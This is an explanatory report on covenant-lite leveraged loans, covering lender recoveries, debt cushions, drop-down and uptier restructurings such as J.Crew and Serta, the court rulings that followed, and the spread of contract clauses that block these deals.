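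Studies of completed defaults leave out losses that are still to come. Badoer and colleagues' sample ends in 2018, so covenant-lite loans made in the few years before then had little time to default.

A lower recovery rate after a long delay doesn't always mean a larger loss, because recovery rates ignore the interest lenders collect before the default. Suppose a covenant leads to an early default in which lenders recover $66 for every $100 they are owed. Without the covenant, the company pays 9% interest for two more years, then defaults and pays $57. If lenders can reinvest money at 9%, they have about $78 after two years with the covenant and $76 without it, so most of the nine-point gap in recovery rates disappears. If they can reinvest at only 5%, they end up better off without the covenant.

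### Does adjusting for rank hide some of the harm?

Adjusting for rank makes sense if the lenders agreed to a low rank at the start, because a second-lien lender would recover less with or without a quarterly test.

Adjusting for a loan's rank is misleading if the loan fell in rank because its contract was weak. Moody's records a company's debts as they stand at default. Suppose a covenant-lite loan starts with first claim on a factory, and the company later uses a gap in the contract to put new debt ahead of it. The loan now ranks second, and its low recovery will look normal in a study that compares it only with other second-ranked loans.

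This could matter because only 30% of the covenant-lite loans in Badoer and colleagues' sample were second-lien or unsecured, but at least half ranked second or lower. So at least a fifth of the loans ranked behind other debt even though they were neither second-lien nor unsecured.

Many of these cases have a more innocent explanation. The LSTA notes that energy companies and retailers often had separate credit lines secured on oil reserves, inventory or unpaid invoices. These lines usually had covenants, ranked ahead of the covenant-lite term loan and could absorb much of the company's value. Lenders would normally have known about them when they made the loan. The studies do not report how many loans ranked low from the start and how many lost their place later, so the size of any hidden harm is unknown.

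Averaging recoveries over all of a company's debt avoids the problem, because moving one lender ahead of another does not change the total. On this measure, Badoer and colleagues found average recoveries of 58.1% at companies with covenant-heavy term loans and 50.5% at those with covenant-lite ones. The 7.6-point difference is only weakly significant and does not account for other differences between the companies, but it suggests that lenders' ranking may not fully explain differences in recovery.

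### The debt cushion

How much first-lien lenders recover also depends on the debt cushion, the share of the borrower's debt that ranks below their loan. S&P research cited by the LSTA found that loans with a 75% cushion recovered 93% on average, while those with a cushion of 25% or less recovered 69%. In large buyouts, the average cushion shrank from 35% of the debt in 2007 to 22% in 2017.

Suppose a company with $500 million of debt is worth $300 million when it defaults. The table shows how much first-lien lenders recover as the cushion of junior debt shrinks.

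| Debt cushion | First-lien debt | First-lien recovery | Recovery on all debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $325 million | 92% | 60% |
| 22% | $390 million | 77% | 60% |
| None | $500 million | 60% | 60% |

The covenants and the company's value are the same in each row. First-lien recoveries fall because more lenders share the first claim, while lenders as a group lose the same $200 million.

Thinner cushions are probably one reason recoveries have fallen on both covenant-heavy and covenant-lite loans. Moody's Ratings links the decline in junior debt to lower recoveries on first-lien term loans. It adds that many companies described as having only first-lien debt also have revolvers or asset-based credit lines that rank ahead of the term loan. Swedroe summarizes a similar argument by Shiloh Bates, chief investment officer of Flat Rock Global, who blames competition among lenders for both thinner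 cushions and weaker contracts. If Bates is right, covenant-lite loans may often have had thin cushions too, which would explain part of the raw gap in recoveries. Neither Davydenko and colleagues nor Badoer and colleagues adjusted their recovery estimates for the cushion.

A loan with a thin cushion of junior debt isn't always riskier, because the company may have less debt overall. The LSTA (2020) describes a Covenant Review analysis of loans to companies with only senior debt. In 2019 these companies' debt averaged 4.4 times EBITDA, compared with 5.9 times for companies that also had junior debt, and their loan contracts were tighter in nearly every category. If a quarter of the 5.9 is junior, senior debt is about 4.4 times EBITDA in both cases. First-lien lenders would then recover about the same amount from equally valuable companies, with or without the cushion. The deals without junior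 debt were also smaller, so the figures don't prove that lenders demanded tighter contracts to make up for the missing cushion.

Lenders seem to have charged only slightly more for a thinner cushion. In Badoer and colleagues' estimates for sponsors' acquisitions, a cushion 13 points thinner (the drop from 2007 to 2017) was associated with a first-lien spread 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points higher. Going by the S&P figures, such a drop would lower recoveries by about 5 or 6 points. If 4% of borrowers default each year, that costs lenders at least 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly three times the extra spread. This is a crude comparison of averages from different samples, but it gives little reason to think lenders were fully paid for the lost protection.

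### What a lower recovery rate costs

Lenders' expected loss is the share of loans that default multiplied by the share of the defaulted amount that lenders don't recover. If 4% of loans default each year, the expected yearly loss is 1.36% at a recovery rate of 66% (4% of 34%) and 1.72% at a recovery rate of 57%. The difference of 0.36 percentage points comes to $1.8 million a year on $500 million of loans.

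The next table shows how this extra loss changes with the default rate and the recovery gap. The five-point gap is the best guess from the adjusted studies, and the nine-point gap is from Moody's. The 14-point gap is near the pessimistic end of the range that Davydenko and colleagues estimate after adjusting for rank and loan type.

| Yearly default rate | 5-point gap | 9-point gap | 14-point gap |
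|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points | 0.28 points |
| 4% | 0.20 points | 0.36 points | 0.56 points |
| 6% | 0.30 points | 0.54 points | 0.84 points |

A 4% default rate is within the range of recent estimates. J.P. Morgan put the American leveraged loan default rate at 1.96% in October 2026 and expects 4.5% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027*, 2026). *Q1 LMT Covenant, Spread Changes Pre- and Post-Transaction, By the Numbers* (Miller, 2026) cites a Fitch rate of 4.9% for the year to March 2026. That rate would have been 1.6% without liability management transactions, which are restructurings outside bankruptcy that change which lenders are paid first or what collateral they hold.

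Estimating yearly losses requires default and recovery rates that cover the same events. Multiplying Fitch's 4.9% default rate by the 57% loss implied by its 43% recovery rate for bankruptcies gives a yearly loss of 2.8%. But most of those defaults were not bankruptcies. If lenders recovered 72% in the liability management transactions, as they did in distressed exchanges generally, and 43% in the rest, the yearly loss would be about 1.8%.

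The example also assumes that covenants have no effect on the default rate. If covenant-lite borrowers defaulted at a rate of 3.2% instead of 4%, lenders would lose about the same on both kinds of loan, despite the nine-point recovery gap. That could happen if some troubled companies avoid default when their lenders don't intervene. The lower default rate would not help lenders if the defaults were only delayed.

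Losses this small are hard to detect in market-wide returns. Davydenko and colleagues compared the returns of American leveraged loans and investment-grade bonds from 2000 to 2020 and found no link between the difference in returns and the covenant-lite share of new loans. But their test could not have detected an extra loss of 0.36 percentage points a year, which is less than a tenth of a point per quarter, because the standard errors in their quarterly estimates were about one percentage point or more.

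It is more useful to compare the extra losses with the extra interest lenders receive for covenant-lite terms, which Abuzov and colleagues estimate at about 0.49 percentage points a year. If covenant-lite lenders recover five points less after a default, this premium would cover the extra losses until the annual default rate reached almost 10%. If they recover nine points less, it would cover them up to a rate of about 5.4%. But lenders did not always receive the premium. Becker and Ivashina found that it had fallen to zero by 2014, so any extra losses on loans made without it directly reduced lenders' returns.

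## How do borrowers use weak loan terms against their lenders?

How much lenders recover after a default depends on what the company is worth and who gets paid first. A quarterly test mainly guards against a fall in the company's value. Other covenants protect the lenders' priority by limiting how much senior debt the company can add and which assets it can move out of their reach. Those limits have weakened too, and companies in trouble have used the gaps to raise money at their lenders' expense.

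Borrowers use weak loan terms to carry out liability management transactions, which take place outside bankruptcy. A company can move collateral to a subsidiary that owes the lenders nothing, end a subsidiary's guarantee of the loan, or give a majority of lenders repayment priority over the rest.

### Restrictions full of exceptions

*Weak Credit Covenants* (Ivashina and Vallee, 2020) examines 1,240 leveraged loan agreements. The agreements typically restricted new debt, liens, asset sales, investments, payments to investors and dealings with affiliates, but clauses that weakened these restrictions were as common as the restrictions.

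Some of these clauses, called baskets, let the borrower do something up to a set limit, such as add $100 million of senior secured debt. Others, called carve-outs, exempt a whole type of action, such as second-lien borrowing, without limit.

Together, the exceptions let borrowers take on much more debt. About half of the companies had debt below 5 times EBITDA when they took out the loan, but more than 70% of the contracts let the borrower later add senior secured debt beyond that level. Of the companies that started at 5 times EBITDA, over three quarters could go past 6 times.

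Suppose a company that owes $500 million borrows another $100 million of equally ranked debt to pay a dividend. If the company is later worth $400 million, its original lenders recover 67% of what they are owed instead of 80%.

Buyout loans had the weakest terms. Exceptions were also more common when banks kept less of the loan and when the sponsor had more expertise in credit. Lenders received a modestly higher spread on these loans. Ivashina and Vallee conclude that skilled borrowers took advantage of funds that wanted yield and did not look closely at the contract. They also considered whether the exceptions might help avoid costly renegotiation, but companies with more complicated debts, which should be the hardest to renegotiate, had fewer exceptions.

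Covenant-lite loans, which lack regular financial tests, and loans with weak restrictions are common among the same kinds of borrowers and lenders, but weak restrictions are a separate problem. A loan can require the company to pass a strict financial test every quarter and still let it move its best assets out of the lenders' reach.

### J.Crew moves its trademarks

Most of a borrower's subsidiaries usually pledge their assets as collateral for its loan and guarantee it, which means they must repay it if the borrower doesn't. The borrower can also have "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which don't guarantee the loan and aren't bound by its covenants. A covenant on investments normally limits how much the borrower can transfer to them.

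In December 2016 J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, used exceptions in its loan agreement to put brand trademarks beyond its term lenders' reach. Covenant Review's *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026) describes this type of deal, called a drop-down. The company transfers the asset to an unrestricted subsidiary, which usually ends the existing lenders' lien on the asset. The subsidiary then borrows against the asset from new lenders, who collect from it before the existing lenders can. If the exceptions are large enough, the company doesn't need its existing lenders' consent.

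J.Crew used the new debt mainly to refinance unsecured debt that was about to come due, according to Ivashina and Vallee. The term lenders' former collateral therefore helped pay creditors who had ranked behind them.

Suppose a company owes $500 million on a first-lien loan and is worth $400 million, including a brand worth $150 million. The lenders would recover 80%. If a subsidiary takes the brand, borrows $150 million against it and uses the money to repay unsecured creditors, the original lenders are left with $250 million of assets and recover 50%. They would lose less if the company invested the borrowed money in its business and the investment held its value.

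Ivashina and Vallee studied price movements when J.Crew's restructuring became public in 2017 and found that value shifted from lenders to shareholders at other borrowers whose loan contracts contained many exceptions. Investors evidently had not fully priced the risk when they made those loans. The share price evidence covers only listed companies, though, and private equity sponsors owned many of the most exposed borrowers.

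Covenant Review lists 31 drop-downs between J.Crew's and the end of 2025, excluding securitizations and the PetSmart deal described below. Only about a third involved trademarks or other intellectual property. Companies also moved whole businesses, and the department store chain Neiman Marcus moved real estate in 2018. Many of the clauses lenders now use to block a repeat of J.Crew cover only important intellectual property, so they would not have stopped most of these transfers.

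### PetSmart releases Chewy's guarantee

PetSmart, an American pet store chain, owned the online retailer Chewy, which guaranteed PetSmart's loan. The loan agreement required guarantees only from subsidiaries that PetSmart wholly owned. In 2018 PetSmart moved some of Chewy's shares to an unrestricted subsidiary and gave others to its sponsor. Because PetSmart no longer wholly owned Chewy, the guarantee ended automatically, without a lender vote.

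Losing a guarantee can cost lenders far more than the shares the parent gives away. Suppose a subsidiary has assets worth $200 million and owes $150 million to its own unsecured creditors. With a secured guarantee, the parent's lenders can collect up to $200 million from the subsidiary, ahead of those creditors. If the parent gives away 20% of the shares and the guarantee ends, the subsidiary's creditors are paid first, which leaves $50 million for shareholders. The parent's remaining 80% stake is then worth $40 million.

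Covenant Review says this maneuver remains rare. The released subsidiary usually stays subject to the loan's covenants, as Chewy did, so a company will nearly always prefer to use an unrestricted subsidiary if it can.

### How a majority jumps the line

In the third maneuver, called an uptier, the borrower makes a deal with some of its lenders at the expense of the others. Changing a few of the loan's terms, known as sacred rights, requires the consent of every affected lender. If the loan's repayment priority is not one of those terms, a majority of lenders can vote to allow new debt that ranks ahead of the loan, then swap their own loans for that new debt.

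Suppose ten lenders each hold $50 million of a $500 million loan. Six of them, owed $300 million, approve new senior debt and exchange their loans for it at 74 cents on the dollar. They now hold $222 million of senior debt, and the other four still hold $200 million of the old loan. The table shows what share of its original loan each group recovers at three possible company values.

| Value of the company | All ten, if they had shared equally | The six who moved ahead | The four left behind |
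|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| $300 million | 60% | 74% | 39% |
| $200 million | 40% | 67% | 0% |

The exchange doesn't change the total recovered in any row. If the company is worth $300 million, the majority gains $42 million and the minority loses $42 million. The majority also takes a risk, because it gives up 26 cents on every dollar it was owed. If the company turns out to be worth more than $370 million, the minority recovers a larger share of what it was owed than the majority does, unless the new debt's higher interest makes up the difference.

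The majority often lends new money as well, and that new loan is repaid first. If the six majority lenders lend another $50 million, the company loses all of that money, and the remaining business is worth $300 million, the other four recover only 14% of what they are owed.

### The Serta deal

The best-known uptier was done by Serta Simmons Bedding, an American mattress maker, though the clothing company NYDJ did one earlier, in 2017. Serta borrowed $1.95 billion on a first-lien term loan in November 2016. By 2019 it owed over $2 billion in secured debt, its largest retail partner had restructured, and online rivals were taking market share. The pandemic then closed more than half of its factories.

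Two groups of lenders competed to refinance Serta, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). One group, which included the investment firms Apollo, Angelo Gordon and Gamut, proposed a drop-down of the company's intellectual property. The other consisted of loan funds run by managers such as Eaton Vance and Invesco, and most of these funds had bought their loans at or near full price. They proposed an uptier, which they first described as open to all first- and second-lien lenders.

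Serta negotiated with both groups under confidentiality agreements and pushed each to accept a bigger discount. Eaton Vance suggested to Apollo that they stop this "race to the bottom", but Apollo thought the agreements ruled out any serious discussion. An Eaton Vance representative later testified that Serta had all the leverage, partly because the loan documents were "loose".

Serta chose the loan funds' offer, and the deal closed on June 22, 2020. The winning group held $992 million, or 52.6%, of the first-lien loan. It voted to allow new debt that ranked ahead of that loan and exchanged its own loans for $734 million of the new debt. Some of its members also lent Serta another $200 million. The other lenders, who held $895 million, could not take part and now ranked behind both. Some of them had offered the winning group $30 million to abandon the deal. The day before closing, Serta added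 the main excluded lenders to a list of investors who could not buy more of its loans. They needed the winning group's permission to get off the list.

The exchange cut the principal Serta owed on those loans by 26%, but the new debt carried more than double the old interest rate, so Serta's interest payments to these lenders rose.

### Six years in court

The loan agreement gave every lender a "sacred right" to share payments in proportion to its holdings. Serta and the winning group relied on an exception for "open market purchases", which allowed the company to buy back loans from individual lenders.

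A New York court refused to block the deal in June 2020. Serta filed for bankruptcy in January 2023, and Judge David Jones, then of the Houston bankruptcy court, upheld the exchange that year. According to Paul, Weiss' *Appellate Review of Uptier Transactions*, the court reasoned that the deal was a product of the open market because several groups of creditors had been negotiating with Serta.

On December 31, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling. It held that an open market purchase must take place on a market generally open to buyers and sellers, in this case the secondary market for syndicated loans. Serta had instead negotiated privately with lenders it chose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In November 2025 the bankruptcy court dismissed the claims against Serta because the company's reorganization plan had cancelled them, leaving the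 winning lenders to defend the deal.

After a trial in March 2026, Judge Christopher Lopez ruled on July 7 that those lenders had breached the sharing clause and owed $261.13 million in damages. Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026) calls this the first successful court challenge to an uptier based on the open market exception.

The excluded lenders held 47.4% of the loan, so they were entitled to the same share of the $734 million of new debt that the winning group received, or $348 million. Under the sharing clause, the winning group should have bought that amount of the excluded lenders' loans at face value. The loans were trading at 25 cents on the dollar when the deal closed, so the excluded lenders lost 75 cents on each dollar they should have been able to sell, a total of $261 million, or about 29% of the loans they held. Six years of interest at 9% adds $142 million, according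 to the newsletter Back in (the) Black.

Judge Lopez rejected the argument that the excluded lenders deserved less because they had proposed an aggressive deal of their own. Serta never accepted their proposal, and one of the winning lenders had sent Serta a drop-down proposal too.

Collecting the money may be difficult. Proskauer's *Finally Put to Bed* notes that each lender owes only its own share. According to Octus, the excluded lenders said before the trial that some of the more than 300 participating lenders, including CLOs, had already dissolved and distributed their assets. Funds managed by Invesco have since reached a confidential settlement that ended appeals of the decision, according to Law360's *Invesco Funds Settle In Serta Uptier Ch. 11 Appeal*.

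### Why the ruling did not stop uptiers

The Fifth Circuit decided what "open market purchase" meant in Serta's contract but left open whether a majority can put new debt ahead of a minority's loans. Borrowers soon found other ways to favor one group of lenders.

Covenant Review describes how the company Better Health reportedly got around sharing rules, which usually apply only among lenders in the same class of loan. The favored lenders agreed to extend the repayment date of their own loans, which needed no one else's consent and put them in a separate class. The company could then exchange that entire class for senior debt, because every lender in it got the same treatment. Confluence, another borrower, reportedly created a new class by borrowing an extra $60 million, then exchanged the new loans.

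Borrowers also rewrote the exception in new contracts. In 2025, 36% of new syndicated loans explicitly allowed private buybacks from selected lenders or avoided the phrase "open market purchase", up from 23% in 2024.

Other courts have been reluctant to protect lenders beyond the wording of their contracts. Releasing the collateral for Incora's bonds required approval from holders of two thirds of the debt. In March 2022 the company lacked that support, so it issued additional bonds with the consent of a simple majority and used the new votes to reach two thirds. A bankruptcy judge voided part of the deal, but a federal district judge upheld it in December 2025, writing that the excluded holders could have bargained for protection and had not. Those holders appealed to the Fifth Circuit in January 2026.

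Covenant Review counted 14 liability management transactions from 2013 to 2019, and another 14 in 2020 alone. There were 30 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. The Fifth Circuit's decision did not end uptiers, which were part of 37 of the 2025 deals. The count depends somewhat on judgment because there is no agreed definition of these transactions.

Miller counts 11 deals involving syndicated loans in the first quarter of 2026, roughly the same pace. Deals of this kind accounted for 3.3 percentage points of Fitch's 4.9% default rate for the year to March 2026, or about two thirds of it.

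### Rescue or delay

The main defense of these deals is that they can keep a viable company out of a costly bankruptcy. In *Three Faces of Creditor-on-Creditor Aggression*, the law professor Douglas Baird argues that active lenders may take value from passive ones and still bring in money that saves the business. A transfer between lenders doesn't in itself destroy value, and professional investors can charge for the risk in advance. The waste comes from what lenders spend fighting over the money and from deals that only postpone failure.

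Suppose the company in the earlier example is worth $300 million, but a bankruptcy would cost 20% of that. If the ten lenders shared the remaining $240 million, each would recover 48% of what it is owed. An uptier that avoids bankruptcy saves $60 million, and the majority recovers 74%. The minority recovers only 39%, so a successful rescue can leave some lenders worse off than a bankruptcy would.

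A majority's approval doesn't prove that a deal is good. In one of Baird's examples, a company owes its creditors $100, and they would get $95 if it closed today. It proposes to stay open, with a 50% chance of repaying everyone and a 50% chance of ending up worth $50. Creditors who vote for the plan can swap each dollar of debt for 90 cents of senior debt and some shares.

If a majority accepts, a creditor who refused will get either full payment or nothing, an average of 50 cents on the dollar. A creditor who accepted will get at least 90 cents or at least 50 cents, an average of at least 70. Each creditor therefore has reason to accept, even though all would get 95 cents if they all refused.

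Baird points out that this trap works only if creditors can't organize, and large funds usually can. Many now sign cooperation agreements, promising to negotiate as a group. Some groups try to include nearly every lender, but others admit only enough to form a majority, which can then do to the rest what Serta's winning group did. Baird therefore thinks creditors' ability to form factions is the bigger problem today.

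Of the 148 companies that Covenant Review had tracked after these deals, 37, or 25%, had gone bankrupt by mid-January 2026. That matches Moody's finding that about a quarter of companies default again after a distressed exchange. The share will probably rise, because most of the deals were less than three years old.

Some companies gained very little time. The department store company Saks went bankrupt about seven months after its June 2025 deal. STG Logistics lasted about 15 months and entered bankruptcy with a plan to eliminate 91% of its debt. Serta lasted two and a half years, then entered bankruptcy planning to cut its debt from $1.9 billion to $315 million. Several other companies, including the travel technology company Sabre, avoided bankruptcy but needed a second deal.

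These deals often do little to fix the company's business problems, and they can make its debt more expensive. Miller found that the average spread rose by 2.37 percentage points in deals made in early 2026, the largest increase on record, compared with 0.92 points in 2025. For an already struggling company with $500 million of debt, a 2.37-point increase adds nearly $12 million a year in interest.

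Failure rates alone don't show whether the deals did more good than harm. Companies that attempt them are already in trouble, and some of the 37 might have gone bankrupt sooner without a deal. Three quarters had not gone bankrupt, but nobody knows how many of those would have survived without a deal. A fair test would compare companies that did these deals with equally distressed companies that went straight into bankruptcy.

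Fitch's recovery data, which Covenant Review reproduces, allow only a rough version of that comparison. Among companies that left bankruptcy in 2024, first-lien lenders as a group recovered 44% if the company had previously done a liability management transaction and 48% if it had not. The difference is small, and weaker companies may have been more likely to attempt these transactions.

The gaps between lenders to the same company were sometimes far larger. At the cruise and ferry operator Hornblower, the lenders with priority recovered everything, while those who had stayed out of the deal recovered about 15.5%. At Casa Systems, by contrast, the two groups agreed to share equally and each recovered about 18%.

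### What a quarterly test could have changed

A maintenance covenant could make these deals harder by forcing the company to negotiate with its lenders earlier. In return for a waiver, lenders could demand that the company close the baskets it would need for a drop-down.

Without a covenant test, the company can choose when to negotiate and with which lenders. It can wait until its loans trade at a steep discount, then invite rival groups of lenders to bid against each other. Lenders who could sell for only 40 cents on the dollar are more likely to accept 74 cents in senior debt.

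A link between covenant-lite lending and these maneuvers is plausible, but the maneuvers don't depend on the lack of a financial maintenance test. J.Crew used exceptions to its investment limits, PetSmart used a clause on guarantees, and Serta used a majority vote and a disputed exception to the sharing rules. A covenant-heavy loan can contain all of these terms.

An early covenant breach would probably help lenders more against a drop-down than against an uptier. All the existing lenders lose when the borrower moves collateral out of their reach, so they share an interest in stopping it. In an uptier, the majority that would decide whether to waive the breach also stands to gain from the deal. It could use the breach to negotiate a better position for itself, which would leave the minority no safer.

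The timing only weakly supports a link. Covenant-lite loans already made up 70% of new leveraged loans in 2015, but these transactions stayed rare until 2020. The delay could mean that other causes mattered more, or that few covenant-lite borrowers were in serious trouble before then.

Most companies doing these deals today have covenant-lite loans, but this is also weak evidence that the missing test matters, because most other companies in the syndicated market have them too. Useful evidence would come from comparing covenant-lite and covenant-heavy borrowers that are in similar distress and have similar exceptions in their contracts, which none of these studies does.

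The closest evidence, from Ivashina and Vallee, points to the exceptions in loan terms. Their count of weakening clauses explained how other borrowers' loans reacted to the J.Crew case, while measures of contract weakness from earlier research explained little. Borrowers have also used weak terms against lenders in private credit, where quarterly tests are more common. In June 2024 the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a subsidiary that did not guarantee its private loan.

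## Where did creditor protections survive or return?

Maintenance covenants disappeared mainly from large syndicated loans to heavily indebted companies. They are still common in loans to safer companies, in revolving credit lines, in smaller private credit deals and in project finance. Since 2020, lenders have won new clauses against some of the maneuvers through which they had lost collateral or repayment priority.

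### Loans that kept the quarterly test

Davydenko and colleagues observed in 2020 that companies with investment-grade ratings (BBB− or better) had shown no similar tendency to drop covenants, even though they rarely default. The researchers think this is because a solvent company that breaches a covenant can refinance or sell assets and repay its lenders in full. In the study's data, however, the safest companies took covenant-lite loans more often than moderately indebted ones did.

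In private credit, Sidley's *Financial Covenants in Private Credit Transactions* (2026) describes quarterly leverage tests as the main financial covenant in the vast majority of deals. The limit typically lets EBITDA fall 25–35% below the projections the lender saw before closing. Where EBITDA is a poor guide, lenders use other tests, such as requiring a fast-growing software company to keep its annual subscription revenue above a set minimum.

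Sidley links these tests to small groups of lenders that hold their loans to maturity. Their use also depends on the borrower's size. Covenant-lite terms are rare in Europe's smaller private loans but common in larger American ones, and Paul Weiss' *Covenant-Lite Loans Overview* calls them commonplace in direct lending. "The vast majority" therefore describes smaller deals better than large ones.

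A project finance loan pays for a single asset, such as a power plant or a toll road. The borrower has no other business, so the lenders rely on that asset's cash flow for repayment and have good reason to insist on a test of it. The usual test compares the cash flow with the debt payments due. Suppose a project has cash flow of $120 million a year and debt payments of $100 million, a ratio of 1.2. The contract might block dividends if the ratio falls below 1.15 and treat a ratio below 1.05 as a default. If cash flow fell to $110 million, the money would stay in the project, and if it fell to $100 million, the lenders could step in. Most of these contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how far their terms have changed.

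### Why banks kept the covenant on the revolver

Berlin and colleagues read the contracts for 946 leveraged loan deals that public companies signed between 2005 and 2014. Looking at all of a company's loans together, they found that only about 1% of deals had no maintenance covenant. More deals came to give a maintenance covenant to the revolver's lenders but not to the term lenders, an arrangement they call split control rights. The share of deals with this split rose from 1% in 2005 to 12% in 2007, fell to zero in 2008 and 2009, and passed a third in 2014.

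The magazine publisher Time Inc. took out a loan of this kind when it separated from Time Warner in 2014. It took a $700 million term loan designed for institutional investors and arranged a $500 million revolver. The contract capped the company's secured leverage ratio at 2.75, but only for the benefit of the revolver's lenders. Those lenders could waive a breach or change the limit without asking the term lenders.

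This arrangement keeps the number of lenders in a negotiation small. In deals with split control, the revolver had fewer than ten lenders on average, and the agent bank held more than a quarter of it. Term loans designed for institutional investors had about nine times as many lenders as other leveraged term loans.

The banks' covenants had practical effect. About 6% of the companies with split control reported a violation within two years, compared with 8% of the whole sample, and the gap was not statistically significant after adjustments. The limits were somewhat looser than in other deals, but 55% of the split deals applied them every quarter, whether or not the company had drawn on its revolver. The rest had springing covenants, which applied only once the company's borrowing on the revolver passed a set threshold. Excluding revolvers that also had a cap based on collateral value, the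 threshold was never higher than 30% of the revolver, and in 40% of these deals any borrowing triggered the test.

Term lenders can benefit when banks make a struggling company spend less. But they can't rely on banks to do this, because a bank may care more about its own fees or its relationship with the sponsor. Berlin and colleagues accept that the two groups' interests can diverge but argue that term lenders can charge for this risk in advance. The study's sample leaves out most privately owned companies, whose sponsors may have won looser terms.

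### The last covenants are loosening too

Moody's Ratings examined more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025. It concluded that lenders are relaxing their remaining maintenance covenants to win deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans’ Last Line of Defense* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Moodys Warns* (2026) reports that nearly half of the deals with a covenant on the revolver set the debt limit above 8 times EBITDA, and 11% set it at 10 times or more. In Moody's sample from 2019 and 2020, limits generally ranged from 4 to 7.35 times.

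At an interest rate of 9%, a company with debt of 8 times EBITDA spends 72% of its EBITDA on interest. At 10 times it spends 90%, and beyond about 11 times interest exceeds EBITDA. Moody's found leverage limits as high as 15 times EBITDA in private credit. A company could meet such a limit while earning much less than it needs to pay its interest.

Springing covenants also apply later than they used to. Moody's says the usual trigger is now drawing 40% of the revolver, and as much as 50% in private credit, well above the levels that Berlin and colleagues found. Sidley describes sponsor-friendly deals in which the borrower can escape a test after the quarter has ended by repaying part of the revolver before it sends lenders its compliance certificate, typically 45 to 60 days later. By then its treasurer may know that the company would have failed. Other contracts suspend the test temporarily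 after a large acquisition, or raise the limit when the company borrows more.

Moody's blames competition for the higher limits, and the deals offer some support for this. The double-digit limits were mostly in buyouts and in loans that paid dividends to owners, where sponsors do the bargaining. But these companies also usually start with more debt. A company that borrows 7 times its EBITDA needs a limit of about 9.3 times to have a 25% cushion, so part of the increase may reflect higher debt rather than more generous lenders.

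### How much incurrence covenants still restrain borrowers

Term lenders without a maintenance covenant still have incurrence covenants. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2022) examines the covenants in 278 loans that public companies took out between 2017 and 2019, and follows the borrowers to the end of 2020. To isolate the covenants' effect, the paper estimates how much investment changed when a company crossed a covenant threshold, after accounting for the company's distance from that threshold.

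Quarterly investment fell by about 1.8% of a company's capital stock after it crossed an incurrence threshold, and by 0.7–0.9% after it breached a maintenance covenant. For a company with $1 billion of plant and equipment, those are quarterly cuts of about $18 million and $7–9 million. Debt also fell, by about 2.7% of assets after an incurrence threshold was crossed and 1.6% after a maintenance breach.

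The likely reason is that a company over the threshold loses permission to do things its owners want, most often paying dividends. To regain it, the company must reduce its debt relative to its earnings, and spending less on new equipment is one way to do that. Bräuning and colleagues found a similar drop in investment when they looked only at loans whose incurrence covenants did not directly restrict investment.

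These results don't show that incurrence covenants protect lenders better. The incurrence thresholds were tighter, averaging 3.6 times EBITDA compared with 4.4 for maintenance covenants. Companies with both covenants that eventually breached the maintenance covenant had typically been past the incurrence threshold for almost a year, so they had probably already made many of their cuts. Lenders also amended some loans during the pandemic, which made maintenance breaches look less serious than they otherwise would have.

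The restraint is probably weaker at companies with private equity sponsors. Many of these companies start with debt of 5 times EBITDA or more, and their contracts have large baskets that they can use without passing a ratio test. An owner who can still take a dividend through a basket has less reason to make the company pay down debt.

### How blockers spread

A blocker is a clause that forbids a specific maneuver that borrowers have used to strip lenders of collateral or priority. In *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, Buccola and Nini (2024) read more than 600 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022 to see how quickly lenders reacted to the J.Crew and Serta deals.

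Loan terms changed quickly in response to Serta. About 40% of earlier loans already prevented an uptier, mostly by accident, because they kept an old rule against borrowers buying back large amounts of their own loans. Two years after the Serta deal, about 85% of new loans prevented one. The share of loans that explicitly required every lender's consent before the loan could be ranked behind new debt rose from about 10% to 70%.

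The response to J.Crew was slower and narrower. Throughout the period, roughly half of the loans let the borrower create unrestricted subsidiaries, and the amount that borrowers could move into them did not shrink. Clauses to keep intellectual property out of these subsidiaries began to spread only in the second half of 2020, after several more companies had copied J.Crew early in the pandemic.

Buccola and Nini suggest that borrowers have good uses for unrestricted subsidiaries. For example, Scientific Games, a gambling company, made its social gaming business an unrestricted subsidiary in 2016 and sold a minority stake in it to the public in 2019. By contrast, a healthy company gives up little by promising not to do an uptier. Buccola and Nini also argue that if a term persists once everyone understands it, it is probably valuable, or at least not very harmful. That is too generous to the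 market, because a powerful sponsor can also keep a harmful term in the contract.

It is unclear whether prices pushed borrowers to accept the new clauses. *Price Discipline for Non-Price Loan Terms* (Badawi, Buccola and Nini, 2023) studied 282 loans trading at a discount before three companies announced uptiers in the summer of 2020. Around those announcements, loans open to an uptier lost about one percentage point more than protected loans. The difference was barely significant and did not hold up over other reasonable periods.

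So borrowers had little evidence that leaving out a blocker would raise their interest rates. Badawi and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect, because loan prices vary too much for their test to detect one. They think advice from lawyers and trade associations helped spread the clause. The American loan trade association held webinars on uptiers and proposed wording lawyers could use to prevent them.

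Blockers are now close to standard. Miller found a J.Crew blocker in 83% of new American syndicated loans in the first quarter of 2026, and 75% gave all affected lenders the kind of vote that would have stopped Serta. 9fin calls the J.Crew, Serta and PetSmart blockers near-standard for the first half of the year. Two sponsored deals also had a broader clause meant to cover any liability management transaction. In *H1’26 European Leveraged Loans Wrap*, Conway (2026) found J.Crew and Serta blockers in every European buyout and full refinancing that Octus reviewed.

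### What the blockers leave open

Most blockers respond to a particular deal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* lists them beside the cases that prompted them. For example, after Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a subsidiary that did not guarantee its loan, lenders started to restrict what such subsidiaries could own. Like many J.Crew blockers, these restrictions typically cover only important intellectual property.

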